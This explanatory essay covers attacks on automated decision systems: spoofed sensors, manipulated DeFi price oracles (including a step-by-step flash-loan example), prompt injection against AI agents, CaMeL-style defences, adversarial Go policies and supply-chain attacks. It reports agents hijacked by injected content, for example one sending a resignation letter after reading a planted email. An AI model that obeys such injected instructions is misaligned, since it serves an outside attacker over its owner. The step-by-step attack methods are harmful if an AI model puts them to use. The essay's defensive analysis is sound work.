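Some attacks need no electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect lidar beams, which added false objects to the sensor's readings or hid real ones. In a simulator, the altered readings caused Autoware, a self-driving software package, to behave dangerously.

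But a false reading doesn't always lead to an accident. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces each attack from the sensor to the vehicle's behavior and lists the conditions required at each step. Hiding an object from lidar leads to a collision only if the vehicle gives lidar more weight than its other sensors and the attacker keeps the object hidden almost continuously while the vehicle is close. *SLAMSpoof* (2025), which attacks the way a vehicle locates itself by lidar, assumes that the vehicle follows a fixed route and uses no other sensor to find its position.

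### The median and its limits

A standard defense is to install several sensors and take the median, the middle value when the readings stand in order. Suppose five gauges measure the same silo. Three honest gauges read 249, 250 and 252 tonnes, and an attacker makes the other two read 900. In order, the readings are

249, 250, **252**, 900, 900.

The median is 252, while the average would be about 510. If the attacker chooses zero instead, the median is 249.

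If at most *f* of 2*f* + 1 readings are false, the median lies within the range of the honest ones. If the median were higher than every honest reading, then it and the *f* readings above it would all be false, making *f* + 1 false readings, one more than the assumption allows. The same reasoning rules out a median below every honest reading. The proof holds whatever the false sensors report, even if they cooperate. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) also allows its attacker to coordinate arbitrary false readings.

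The attacker can still shift the result within the honest range, between 249 and 252 tonnes in the example. At $200 a tonne, this is worth up to $600 per measurement.

Similar limits apply to systems that change over time, such as a moving truck. Lee, Kim and Shim (2020), in *Fully Distributed Resilient State Estimation based on Distributed Median Solver*, divide the sensors into *N* groups, of which an attacker controls *q*. The defender can identify every such attack only if *q* < *N*/2 and any *N* − 2*q* groups are enough to work out what the system is doing. If two of five groups are false, each group must be sufficient on its own, so five instruments that each measure a different part of the truck's motion would not meet the condition. If an attacker corrupts one of three noiseless sensors, the two good ones agree exactly and expose the third (*Secure State Estimation*, 2015). Real sensors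 are noisy and never agree exactly, so an attacker can hide a small falsehood among ordinary errors, and the defender can only put a bound on its effect.

All these results assume that the attacker reaches only a minority of the sensors. Lee and colleagues justify this by the attacker's limited resources, which is reasonable if each sensor requires a separate break-in. But suppose the grain service fits a truck with five GPS receivers, and a thief drives alongside with one transmitter. All five receivers lock onto the false signal and place the truck 40 kilometers away, so their median does too. The theorem is still correct, but its assumption fails because one transmitter reaches every receiver, and it would do so even if the truck carried 50.

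An aircraft's clocks, its weather radar and the system that warns of high ground all rely on GPS, so a spoofed signal can disturb all of them at once. As a result, pilots flying at a safe altitude have heard the command to pull up. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, cites a researcher's estimate that GPS interference affects around 900 flights a day.

Sensors that work on different physical principles are a better form of redundancy. Pilots can compare GPS with inertial instruments, which track motion from inside the aircraft, and with radio beacons on the ground. An attacker then has to fool several devices at once and keep their readings consistent. This is harder, but researchers have found ways to deceive several combinations of sensors. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) cites attacks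 that shift a GPS position too slowly for a receiver paired with inertial sensors to detect. Some receivers use several antennas to detect when all the signals come from one place, but *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) describes spoofers that counter this by using one transmitting antenna for each receiving antenna.

Software can also reject physically implausible readings, such as a truck that jumps 40 kilometers in a second, so an attacker has to be patient or well informed. But *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (2019) concedes that looking for anomalies won't catch an attacker who replaces the readings completely, because the replacement can be a recording of a normal journey, which contains no anomalies.

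### How valid trades produce a false price

A lender that accepts goods as security has to value them, usually by their market price. The best-documented failures of this method come from decentralized finance, or DeFi, in which programs on a blockchain lend and trade automatically. These programs have no direct access to data outside the blockchain, so they depend on an oracle, a program that supplies data such as prices. Many DeFi exchanges are pools that hold two assets and set a price by formula.

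Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000,000. Ignoring fees, anyone may trade dollars for tokens, or tokens for dollars, as long as the number of tokens in the pool times the number of dollars stays at 1,000 × 1,000,000 = 10⁹. The pool's quoted price is its dollars divided by its tokens, or $1,000 per token. A lender uses this price and lends up to half the value of any tokens a borrower pledges. An attacker who owns 400 tokens, worth $400,000, should therefore be able to borrow up to $200,000.

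1. The attacker takes out a flash loan of $1,000,000. This kind of loan needs no security because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction, or the blockchain cancels everything.
2. The attacker spends the $1,000,000 in the pool. The pool now holds $2,000,000, so it must hold 10⁹ ÷ 2,000,000 = 500 tokens, and the attacker receives the other 500. The quoted price is now 2,000,000 ÷ 500 = $4,000.
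3. The attacker pledges the original 400 tokens. The lender values them at 400 × $4,000 = $1,600,000 and lends $800,000.
4. The attacker sells the 500 purchased tokens back to the pool for $1,000,000 and repays the flash loan. The quoted price returns to $1,000.

The attacker keeps $800,000 and abandons tokens worth $400,000, so the lender loses $400,000. Every step followed the rules, and the quote of $4,000 accurately reflected the pool's contents, but the lender was wrong to use it to value 400 tokens.

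A lender is safer if it lends a smaller share of the quoted value or takes its price from a larger pool. Spending *D* dollars in a pool that holds *Y* dollars multiplies the price by (1 + *D*/*Y*)². A lender that lends half the quoted value loses money once the price more than doubles, which takes about $414,000 in this pool. If it lends only a quarter, the price has to more than quadruple, which takes over $1,000,000. Both amounts are ten times higher in a pool ten times as large. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) credits Angeris and Chitra with formal conditions, based on the pool's depth, under which manipulation costs more than it earns. Flash loans weaken this protection because the attacker needs the money only for an instant. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) adds that an attacker who repays within one transaction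 faces no risk that the price will move in the meantime.

*Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) reconstructs a 2020 attack on the lending platform bZx that followed this pattern closely. The attacker borrowed 7,500 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and used part of it to move the price of ether on two exchanges from 268 to 108 units of a dollar-based token. The platform took its price from those two exchanges, so the token seemed worth about two and a half times its real value as collateral. Other platforms showed the old price throughout. The attacker made roughly $635,000.

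The attack on Mango Markets, another exchange, caused a far larger loss and took about half an hour instead of a single transaction. According to the US derivatives regulator, CFTC (2023), Avraham Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts on October 11, 2022, and built a large position that would gain value if Mango's own token, MNGO, rose. He then bought MNGO rapidly on the three exchanges that fed Mango's oracle. The reported price rose more than 13-fold in 30 minutes. Eisenberg used his paper profits as collateral to withdraw over $110 million of other assets, and later returned about $67 million.

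A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and manipulation in 2024, but a judge overturned the verdict the next year. The judge reasoned, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, that the platform had valued the collateral automatically, so Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue". Prosecutors have appealed, arguing that a borrower implicitly promises to repay. Whatever the outcome, a trader whose contracts are programs can't assume that the law will treat a manipulated input as a lie.

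### Who sent a claim, and whether it is true

A digital signature proves that someone with a particular secret key approved a specific message. If the grain service accepts only prices signed by the exchange, a stranger without the key can't get a made-up price accepted. Signatures prevent many kinds of attack, including the simplest forms of GPS spoofing when satellites sign their signals and receivers check the signatures, though most receivers don't yet do this.

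But a signature does not show that the message is true. Signed prices would not have saved Mango, because the oracle correctly reported real trades. A thief may also obtain the signing key. In July 2026 an attacker took $23.75 million from the trading platform Ostium, according to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026). Protos' *More oracle exploits as Ostium loses over $20M* attributes the loss to the suspected theft of the key that signed Ostium's prices. If that account is right, the attacker put valid signatures on false, favorable prices, then opened and closed trades at them.

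An attacker can deceive a satellite navigation receiver without a key and without altering a message. The receiver calculates its distance from a satellite partly from when the signal arrives, and a signature on the contents cannot verify that time. If an attacker retransmits a genuine signal a microsecond late, the satellite seems about 300 meters farther away. *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (2022) examines such attacks on authenticated signals.

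Even a genuine and accurate statement can do damage if the recipient applies it to the wrong thing. The lending platform Ploutos Money used a feed for the price of bitcoin to value USDC, a coin worth one dollar. Protos' *DeFi exploiter targets lending protocols with oracle tricks* reports that someone pledged eight USDC and borrowed 187 ether.

A signature doesn't settle what the signer has promised. In November 2026 a US judge acquitted two brothers charged with defrauding automated traders on Ethereum of $25 million. According to Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), the government hadn't shown that signing part of a block of transactions amounted to a promise that the block was valid.

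### Making deception expensive

Averaging a price over time makes it more expensive to manipulate. If the price in the example is $4,000 for one minute and $1,000 for the other 29, the half-hour average is $1,100. An attack that starts and finishes within one transaction lasts no time, so it doesn't move the average. To raise the average substantially, an attacker must hold the price up for many minutes, while other traders profit by selling at the inflated price. *ACon$^2$* (2022) attributes a loss at the lender Inverse Finance to an averaging period that was too short. It also cites research in which manipulators reduce their costs by colluding with the miners who decide which transactions go through.

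Longer averaging periods cause a different error. Suppose the token's true price falls from $1,000 to $400 and stays there. Six minutes later, the half-hour average is still $880. A lender that lends half the quoted value will lend $440 against a token worth $400, and a borrower can exploit that without manipulating anything. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) treats averaging as a mitigation whose value depends on the application.

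Averaging also protects only the quantities a lender applies it to. Warp Finance accepted shares in a pool as collateral and calculated their value by multiplying the price of each asset by the amount in the pool. It averaged the prices but not the amounts. *Flashot* (2021) shows that the attacker changed the amounts instead of the prices.

A lender that takes the median of several price sources relies on the theorem about sensors, and so on its assumption. That assumption failed at Mango, which had three sources, because Eisenberg bought on all of them. Two sources are too few even against an attacker who controls only one, because the lender can't tell which is wrong. In September 2026 the lender Nostra lost about $3.5 million after an attacker set up a pool with very little money in it and inflated a token's price there. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026), from a site that chronicles such losses,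 reports that the oracle blended the false quote with a correct one and arrived at about 8,306 times the real value. A rule that rejects extreme quotes would have helped, but it may also reject a true price during a crash.

These measures may have had some effect. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds* that flaws in the logic of DeFi programs now account for 55% of losses to flash loan attacks, as attackers move away from manipulating oracles. This could mean that false prices have become harder to produce, or only that other flaws are easier to exploit. Stolen keys and attacks on the bridges that connect blockchains were a bigger danger than false prices in the first half of 2026. Protos attributes to them more than 80% of that period's DeFi losses, which it puts at over $900 million.

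### Making the truth matter less

Unlike all these checks, a limit on exposure doesn't require the lender to know whether a price is true. If the lender in the example never has more than $200,000 outstanding against the token, it can't lose more than that on such loans, even if the quoted price is a million times too high. The limit must cover all borrowers together, since one person can open several accounts, as Eisenberg did. It doesn't prevent deception, and it caps the loss only if the lender's own program enforces it correctly. It also turns away honest borrowers.

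A blockchain can transfer a token and its payment in one transaction, so that either both change hands or neither does, and the buyer doesn't have to trust a promise to deliver. Grain can't be transferred this way. The grain service can withhold payment until it has weighed the cargo on its own weighbridge and the cargo has passed a laboratory test, but then it depends on a sensor and on the laboratory's honesty.

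The service can ask the seller for a deposit when it can check a claim only some of the time. Suppose a seller would gain $90,000 from a false certificate of quality, and inspectors catch one false certificate in three. A seller who is caught gets nothing for the grain and forfeits the deposit. On average, lying then earns two-thirds of $90,000, or $60,000, and costs one-third of the deposit, so it is unprofitable if the deposit exceeds $180,000. This calculation assumes that the seller cares only about the proceeds of this sale. A rival that expects to gain millions by leaving the grain service without stock at harvest time may lie anyway.

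## AI systems that act on the text and images they read

A false price or a spoofed position gives a system false information, but the system still applies its own rules to it. When a language model reads a message, the message can change the rules as well. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of writing to predict how a text continues. Suppose the grain service uses one for the letters and scanned contracts that don't fit its order form. The model is an agent, meaning it can use tools such as the payment system. A supplier adds a line of tiny print to a contract, addressed to any software that reads it, asking for payment before inspection. If the model pays, the supplier has gained control of a tool that belongs to the grain service.

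In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into content that an AI system processes, and the system follows them as if its owner had given them. The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a command to a database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the database a command with a blank in it, then sending the typed text separately to fill the blank. The database has already fixed the command, so the text cannot alter it.

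In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this remedy doesn't work for language models. A language model receives the owner's instructions and the supplier's contract as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can put markers around the contract, but these work only as well as the model has learned to respect them.

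The attack works without a programming error. The processor performs the model's arithmetic exactly as the developer intended, and the harmful payment is a correct result of that arithmetic, so the processor never enters what Dullien calls a weird state.

### Adversarial examples

Image recognition had a similar problem first. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a trained model misclassifies it. If *f*(*x*) is the label a model gives to an image *x*, the attacker looks for a change *δ* such that

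*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*), with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

The second condition is that the change must be too small for a person to notice. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate how each pixel affects the score for a label, then shift every pixel slightly to raise or lower that score. A seller could do this to a photograph of moldy wheat so that the grain service's software grades it as sound.

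Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, recall that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences. One method that did produce meaningful robustness was adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging changes to the input during training and teaches the model to withstand them. It protects only against the kinds of change it searches over. For images, those changes can be defined by a limit, *ε*, on how much the pixels may change. Text has no comparable limit, since two sentences can share no words and still express the same instruction.

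### Tests in which the attacker adapts

Developers have proposed many defenses against prompt injection, and most did well in their original tests, which used fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used attackers that adapt to retest 12 defenses, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its designer's rules. Their automated attackers proposed texts, scored the results, kept what worked and tried again. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. The table gives results for six prompt injection defenses.

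| Defense | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks off trusted text from outside text | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the outside text | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | screens inputs with a second model | above 90% |
| PIGuard | screens inputs with a second model | 71% |
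| MELON | reruns the agent with a dummy request and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

A standard set of fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defenses and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The screening models failed partly because many successful texts looked harmless, presenting the attacker's aim as a routine step that company policy required before the user's task could go ahead. A filter strict enough to stop such texts would also block a lot of honest business correspondence. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in every case.

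These rates are not comparable across defenses because each test followed the original developers' set-up. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, against the filters, access to the filter's own confidence scores. They tested whether each defense could be broken, not how much breaking it would cost. Defense dominance depends on that cost, so the tests don't rule it out, but they suggest that the cost was modest in 2025. Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should call a defense secure if a day on a cluster of rented processors defeats it.

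Retraining a model on more attacks may not help much. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools and a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy failed in 11. The same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so they built a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. Against models trained that way, attackers with about 250 tries broke at most 10% of the 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen as known weak spots.

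### Success rates against recent models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a large public competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent was doing an ordinary job, such as sorting email, and the contestant could fill in one piece of outside content. An attack usually counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

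Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants weren't running out of ideas. But they had advantages that most criminals lack, since they saw the agent's whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for.

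Newer models do much better. Anthropic compares Claude Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in the newer model's July 2026 system card, a document that describes a model's safety tests. Each table entry gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. The models could reason at length before acting.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
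|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The safeguards are separate programs that look for injected instructions in incoming content. In the browsing test, another program also blocked actions that looked dangerous. The improvement has been fast. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 an attacker with 200 attempts broke through Opus 4.6's safeguards 57.1% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, although that test may have used different scenarios.

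The last cell of the table prompted the news site The Decoder to publish *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but it doesn't establish that the problem is solved. If one in 50 such browsing environments were breakable, a sample of 129 would still contain no breakable ones about 7% of the time. The safeguarded model also failed in 4 of the 40 coding scenarios, where the attacker had 20 times as many attempts and had practiced on earlier models rather than Opus 5. Anthropic usually invites outsiders to attack its latest model for a reward, but it had not yet done so for Opus 5.

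Even a low success rate matters when attacks are easy to repeat. In another test, which used attacks that had worked on a range of models, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If the grain service received 50 such messages a day, about one would succeed every ten days. In the same test, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was 3.1%, which would mean more than one successful attack a day.

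Repeated attacks don't always succeed, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time, and that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the second figure would be over 99%. In some scenarios, nearly every attack apparently fails, so a defender who could identify those scenarios in advance might limit the agent to tasks of that kind.

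### Whether anyone expects a complete solution

David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection completely. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. He argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable". He advises developers to limit what the system can do, and not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

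The developers largely agree. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, like scams against people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI trained a language model to attack its own web-browsing agent, Atlas. The attacking model rehearsed each attack in a simulator and learned from the result. In one test it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI used such findings to retrain the agent. It expects to stay ahead of outside attackers because it can see its model's internal reasoning and they can't.

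The Decoder objects to the comparison with scams. It argues that users can learn to recognize a scam but only the developer can repair a model, and that the comparison makes the failure sound acceptable. It also doubts that AI agents could safely trade with each other while the flaw remains.

David C's reasoning shows that nothing in how a language model is built guarantees that it will keep instructions separate from data. It doesn't show that every such model has a weakness that attackers have the resources to find. The evidence for that comes from tests, in which attackers with enough attempts have broken every model in some setting, though they now need many more attempts than they did a year ago.

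### Superhuman players with simple weaknesses

Even a system that is far better than humans at its task can have failures like these. Programs have played the board game Go better than any human for years. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, then the leading program. The opponent did not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength by steering it into positions where it blundered badly. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

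In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three ways to fix KataGo's weakness: training on hand-made examples of the trick, training repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the network's design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against the improved program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the original "cyclic" attack, which involves stones arranged in a ring. Tseng and colleagues had considered Go a favorable case for defense because the game is narrow and players expect an opponent to be hostile.

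The attackers in these studies could practice against a program that didn't change. A program that could detect unusual losses and retrain overnight would be harder to exploit repeatedly, but one loss may be enough for the attacker if the stakes are high. The results show that a program can be very skilled against ordinary opponents and still make a gross error that those opponents never provoke.

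Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between language models' capability and their robustness. Across the 13 models they tested, the correlation between scores on a difficult science exam and attackers' success rates was −0.31, which could easily be chance in so small a sample. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, both scored around 85% on the exam, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Among the three Claude models, however, the more capable ones were more robust.

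The contrast is even sharper in the Opus 5 system card. Without safeguards, attacks in the browsing test succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, and only 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most such differences to how developers train their models. Deliberate effort therefore seems to improve robustness, and general ability is a poor substitute for that effort. A highly capable defender could make the effort itself, but a highly capable attacker would also search harder for weaknesses. OpenAI notes that its automated attacker improves whenever its underlying language model does.

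### Planning before reading

A designer can arrange a system so that hostile text never reaches the part that decides what to do, instead of training a model to ignore such text. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. Suppose the grain service's owner asks it to pay Hill Farm's latest invoice.

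1. A privileged model, the planner, sees the owner's request but no outside content. It writes a plan in the form of a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount, look up Hill Farm's account in the service's own records, and pay.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the plan line by line. Only the interpreter can use tools.
3. At the second step of the plan, the interpreter hands the invoice to a quarantined model. This model has no tools, and it returns only the kind of value that the plan asks for, here a sum of money.
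4. The interpreter labels the value with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, a rule in conventional code checks the labels and allows or refuses the action.

Simon Willison, a programmer, had already proposed the division between the two models in 2023. The division stops an invoice from adding steps to the plan. But if the plan took the account number from the invoice, an attacker could supply their own number, and the planned payment would go to them. The labels and rules exist to prevent this.

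Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any of it runs. One of their rules reads

**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

The letters **AG** mean "at every point on every possible path through the plan". Under the rule, whenever the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. This would block the payment to Hill Farm, because the amount comes from the supplier's invoice. The owner would have to relax the rule, perhaps by accepting an untrusted amount up to the sum in the signed contract.

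CaMeL guarantees that no text in the invoice can add a step or send a labeled value where a rule forbids it, even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model. This guarantee depends on the interpreter working correctly, the owner's request being genuine and the rules expressing what the owner wants. The interpreter and the rules are part of the trusted computing base and may have ordinary flaws. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that the plans use a form of Python, a programming language whose features make it hard to prove where information can flow.

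### What the design costs

*SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks for agents. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, the paper's own design, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL to do it, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

CaMeL loses tasks partly because its planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, found that the planner needed a full description of each tool's output format in advance. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job. That is plausible inside one company, but a trader would need such descriptions from every partner and would depend on them staying accurate. An agent that operates a computer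 through its screen has a similar difficulty. The version in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) writes its entire plan, with branches for different situations, before it looks at the screen.

The rules also account for some of the drop in completed tasks. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the rules switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the rules on, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The paper reports that another design, RANDORI, achieved nearly perfect security while completing about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, so separating plans from data may not inherently reduce task completion.

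Some harms remain under any of these designs. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the rules off, CaMeL's planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents determined the agent's actions and the separation between the models was defeated. In another case, the user asks the agent to make a payment described in a document that an attacker has changed. CaMeL's developers exclude this case from the attacks they aim to stop. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that four independent designs leave much the same cases unsolved, and calls them the semantic limit of defenses that track where information flows. If the user wants the money sent wherever the document specifies, a rule against using the document to set the destination also blocks the task.

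The same limit applies to decisions that involve no explicit instructions. Suppose the grain service has the quarantined model read six offers and pick the best by returning a number from one to six. A seller who can influence the model's choice wins the contract, even though the plan ran as written and the payment went to an approved supplier.

### Current models, or any agent that learns from others

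Part of the weakness is specific to current models. A competent clerk would rarely obey a stranger's instruction in tiny print, and the figures for 2026 suggest that developers can make this error rare in models too. Future models might also receive instructions through a channel that outsiders can't write to. Attackers have a further advantage today because models resemble each other. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks which had broken Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models in the competition. An attacker can therefore practice in private on a model similar to the target, while a swindler has no copy of his victim to practice on.

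But even a perfect channel for instructions wouldn't make an agent secure, because information is supposed to change what an agent does. "The port closes at five" contains no command, yet the grain service should send its trucks earlier if it believes the message. Let *d*(*m*) be the agent's action after it reads a message *m*. If *d*(*m*) is the same for every *m*, the agent learns nothing from its messages. If it varies, a sender who finds the right message can cause any action in the range of *d*. This is true of human buyers and of any future machine. A more intelligent agent can shrink the range by checking claims and discounting what interested parties say, but it can't reduce the range to a single action and still learn from the sender.

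The owner can also limit the set with conventional code that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. David C cites a simple version of this idea, in which a model that processes information from some party should have its privileges reduced to that party's own. A model that reads a supplier's letters could then do nothing that the supplier couldn't do directly. That is too strict for a buying agent, which must commit its owner's money in response to a seller's words. Suppose instead that the code lets the agent buy up to 1,000 tonnes of wheat a day, at no more than $210 a tonne. If wheat is worth $200 a tonne, a rival who controls every word the agent reads can make it overpay by at most $10,000 a day, assuming that the grain arrives. But if the market price rises to $220, the agent can't buy any wheat until someone changes the limit.

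## Software updates and supply chains

The limits on what the grain service's buying agent may spend are code, and someone must be able to change that code when the price of wheat rises. A rival who gains control of the update process can delete the limits or replace the agent with their own program, without needing to deceive the agent.

The owner could prevent this by making the software impossible to change, but it would then keep every flaw that anyone later found in it. Many of the small devices with Ripple20 flaws are close to this situation because they are hard to repair. The owner therefore has to choose between a system that becomes more exposed as people learn about it and one that gives outsiders a route to replace its code. Even flawless software would need updates, because the banks, carriers and customs offices it deals with change their formats.

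Most owners accept updates. They then depend on a supply chain, meaning all the people, firms and tools that produce and deliver their software.

### A signed update, step by step

Suppose the maker of the grain service's weighbridge releases version 8 of its software to repair a flaw in version 7.

1. Build. The maker runs a compiler, a program that translates source code, which people write and read, into an executable, which the machine runs. An attacker who controls the computer that does this can add code after reviewers have approved the source. Every later check will treat the addition as genuine.
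2. Sign. The maker calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the executable, and signs it with a secret key. An attacker who has the key can approve any program.
3. Distribute. The maker copies the update to servers, some of which belong to other firms. An attacker who controls a server can't alter version 8 without invalidating the signature, but can withhold it and can see which customers still lack it.
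4. Check. The weighbridge recalculates the hash and verifies the signature. If the checking code has a flaw, an attacker may not need a key at all. Android's Master Key flaws, in which the verifier and the installer parsed the same package differently, were at this step.
5. Install. The weighbridge replaces version 7 and restarts. Updates often run with full privileges, so a malicious one controls the whole machine, including the code that will check the next update.
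6. Prevent rollback. The weighbridge records that it has version 8 and refuses anything older. Without this rule, an attacker could send version 7 again, with its genuine signature, and exploit the old flaw.

SUIT, an internet standard for updating small devices, works in much the same way. It prevents rollback with a sequence number that increases with every update, as *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices* (2021) explains.

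An attacker can misuse a signing key without stealing it. In 2008 an intruder at the Linux company Red Hat got its signing system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. Red Hat believed the key itself was safe, because nobody could extract it without physical access to special hardware. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) treats the ability to have arbitrary files signed as equivalent to possessing the key, since customers' machines accept the signatures either way.

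Refusing old versions doesn't help a weighbridge that never hears of version 8. In a freeze attack, someone keeps repeating the maker's last genuine answer, "version 7 is current", while exploiting the flaw in version 7. Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) partly to limit such attacks. TUF divides the supplier's authority among four roles:

- the root role specifies which keys belong to every role
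- the targets role lists the genuine updates
- the release role lists the files that belong together, so nobody can mix files from different dates
- the timestamp role frequently signs a notice of the latest release, and each notice soon expires

A weighbridge can detect from an expired notice that something is wrong, but it can't force the update to arrive. An attacker who can answer the weighbridge's requests needs either the root role's keys or the keys of all three other roles to install malicious software on it. Checking the expiry date requires a correct clock. If the weighbridge gets the time from GPS, someone who spoofs the signal could make an old notice look fresh.

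An attacker can use rollback protection against a device's owner. The Update Framework's *Security* describes a "fast-forward" attack, in which the attacker raises a recorded version number so high that the device rejects all later genuine updates as too old.

### Attacks on source code, builds and distribution

SolarWinds, a US company, sold a program called Orion for managing computer networks. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a tool that intruders used to corrupt the build, which checked every second whether the build server was compiling Orion. When it was, the tool replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, a hidden means of access, and then restored the original. It also verified that the file was the expected one, because a mismatch might have caused an error that developers would investigate. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out through its normal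 update process, according to Krebs on Security (2021).

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Customers who checked the update's signature would have found it valid. The intruders pursued a much smaller number of valuable targets, including federal agencies. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

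The 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a free compression package that most versions of Linux include, came from one of the package's maintainers. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, contributed useful work for about two years and gained the right to publish releases. This person then hid malicious code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated the code during a build was in the published release archives but not in the public source repository. On some systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then, it had mainly reached test versions of Linux.

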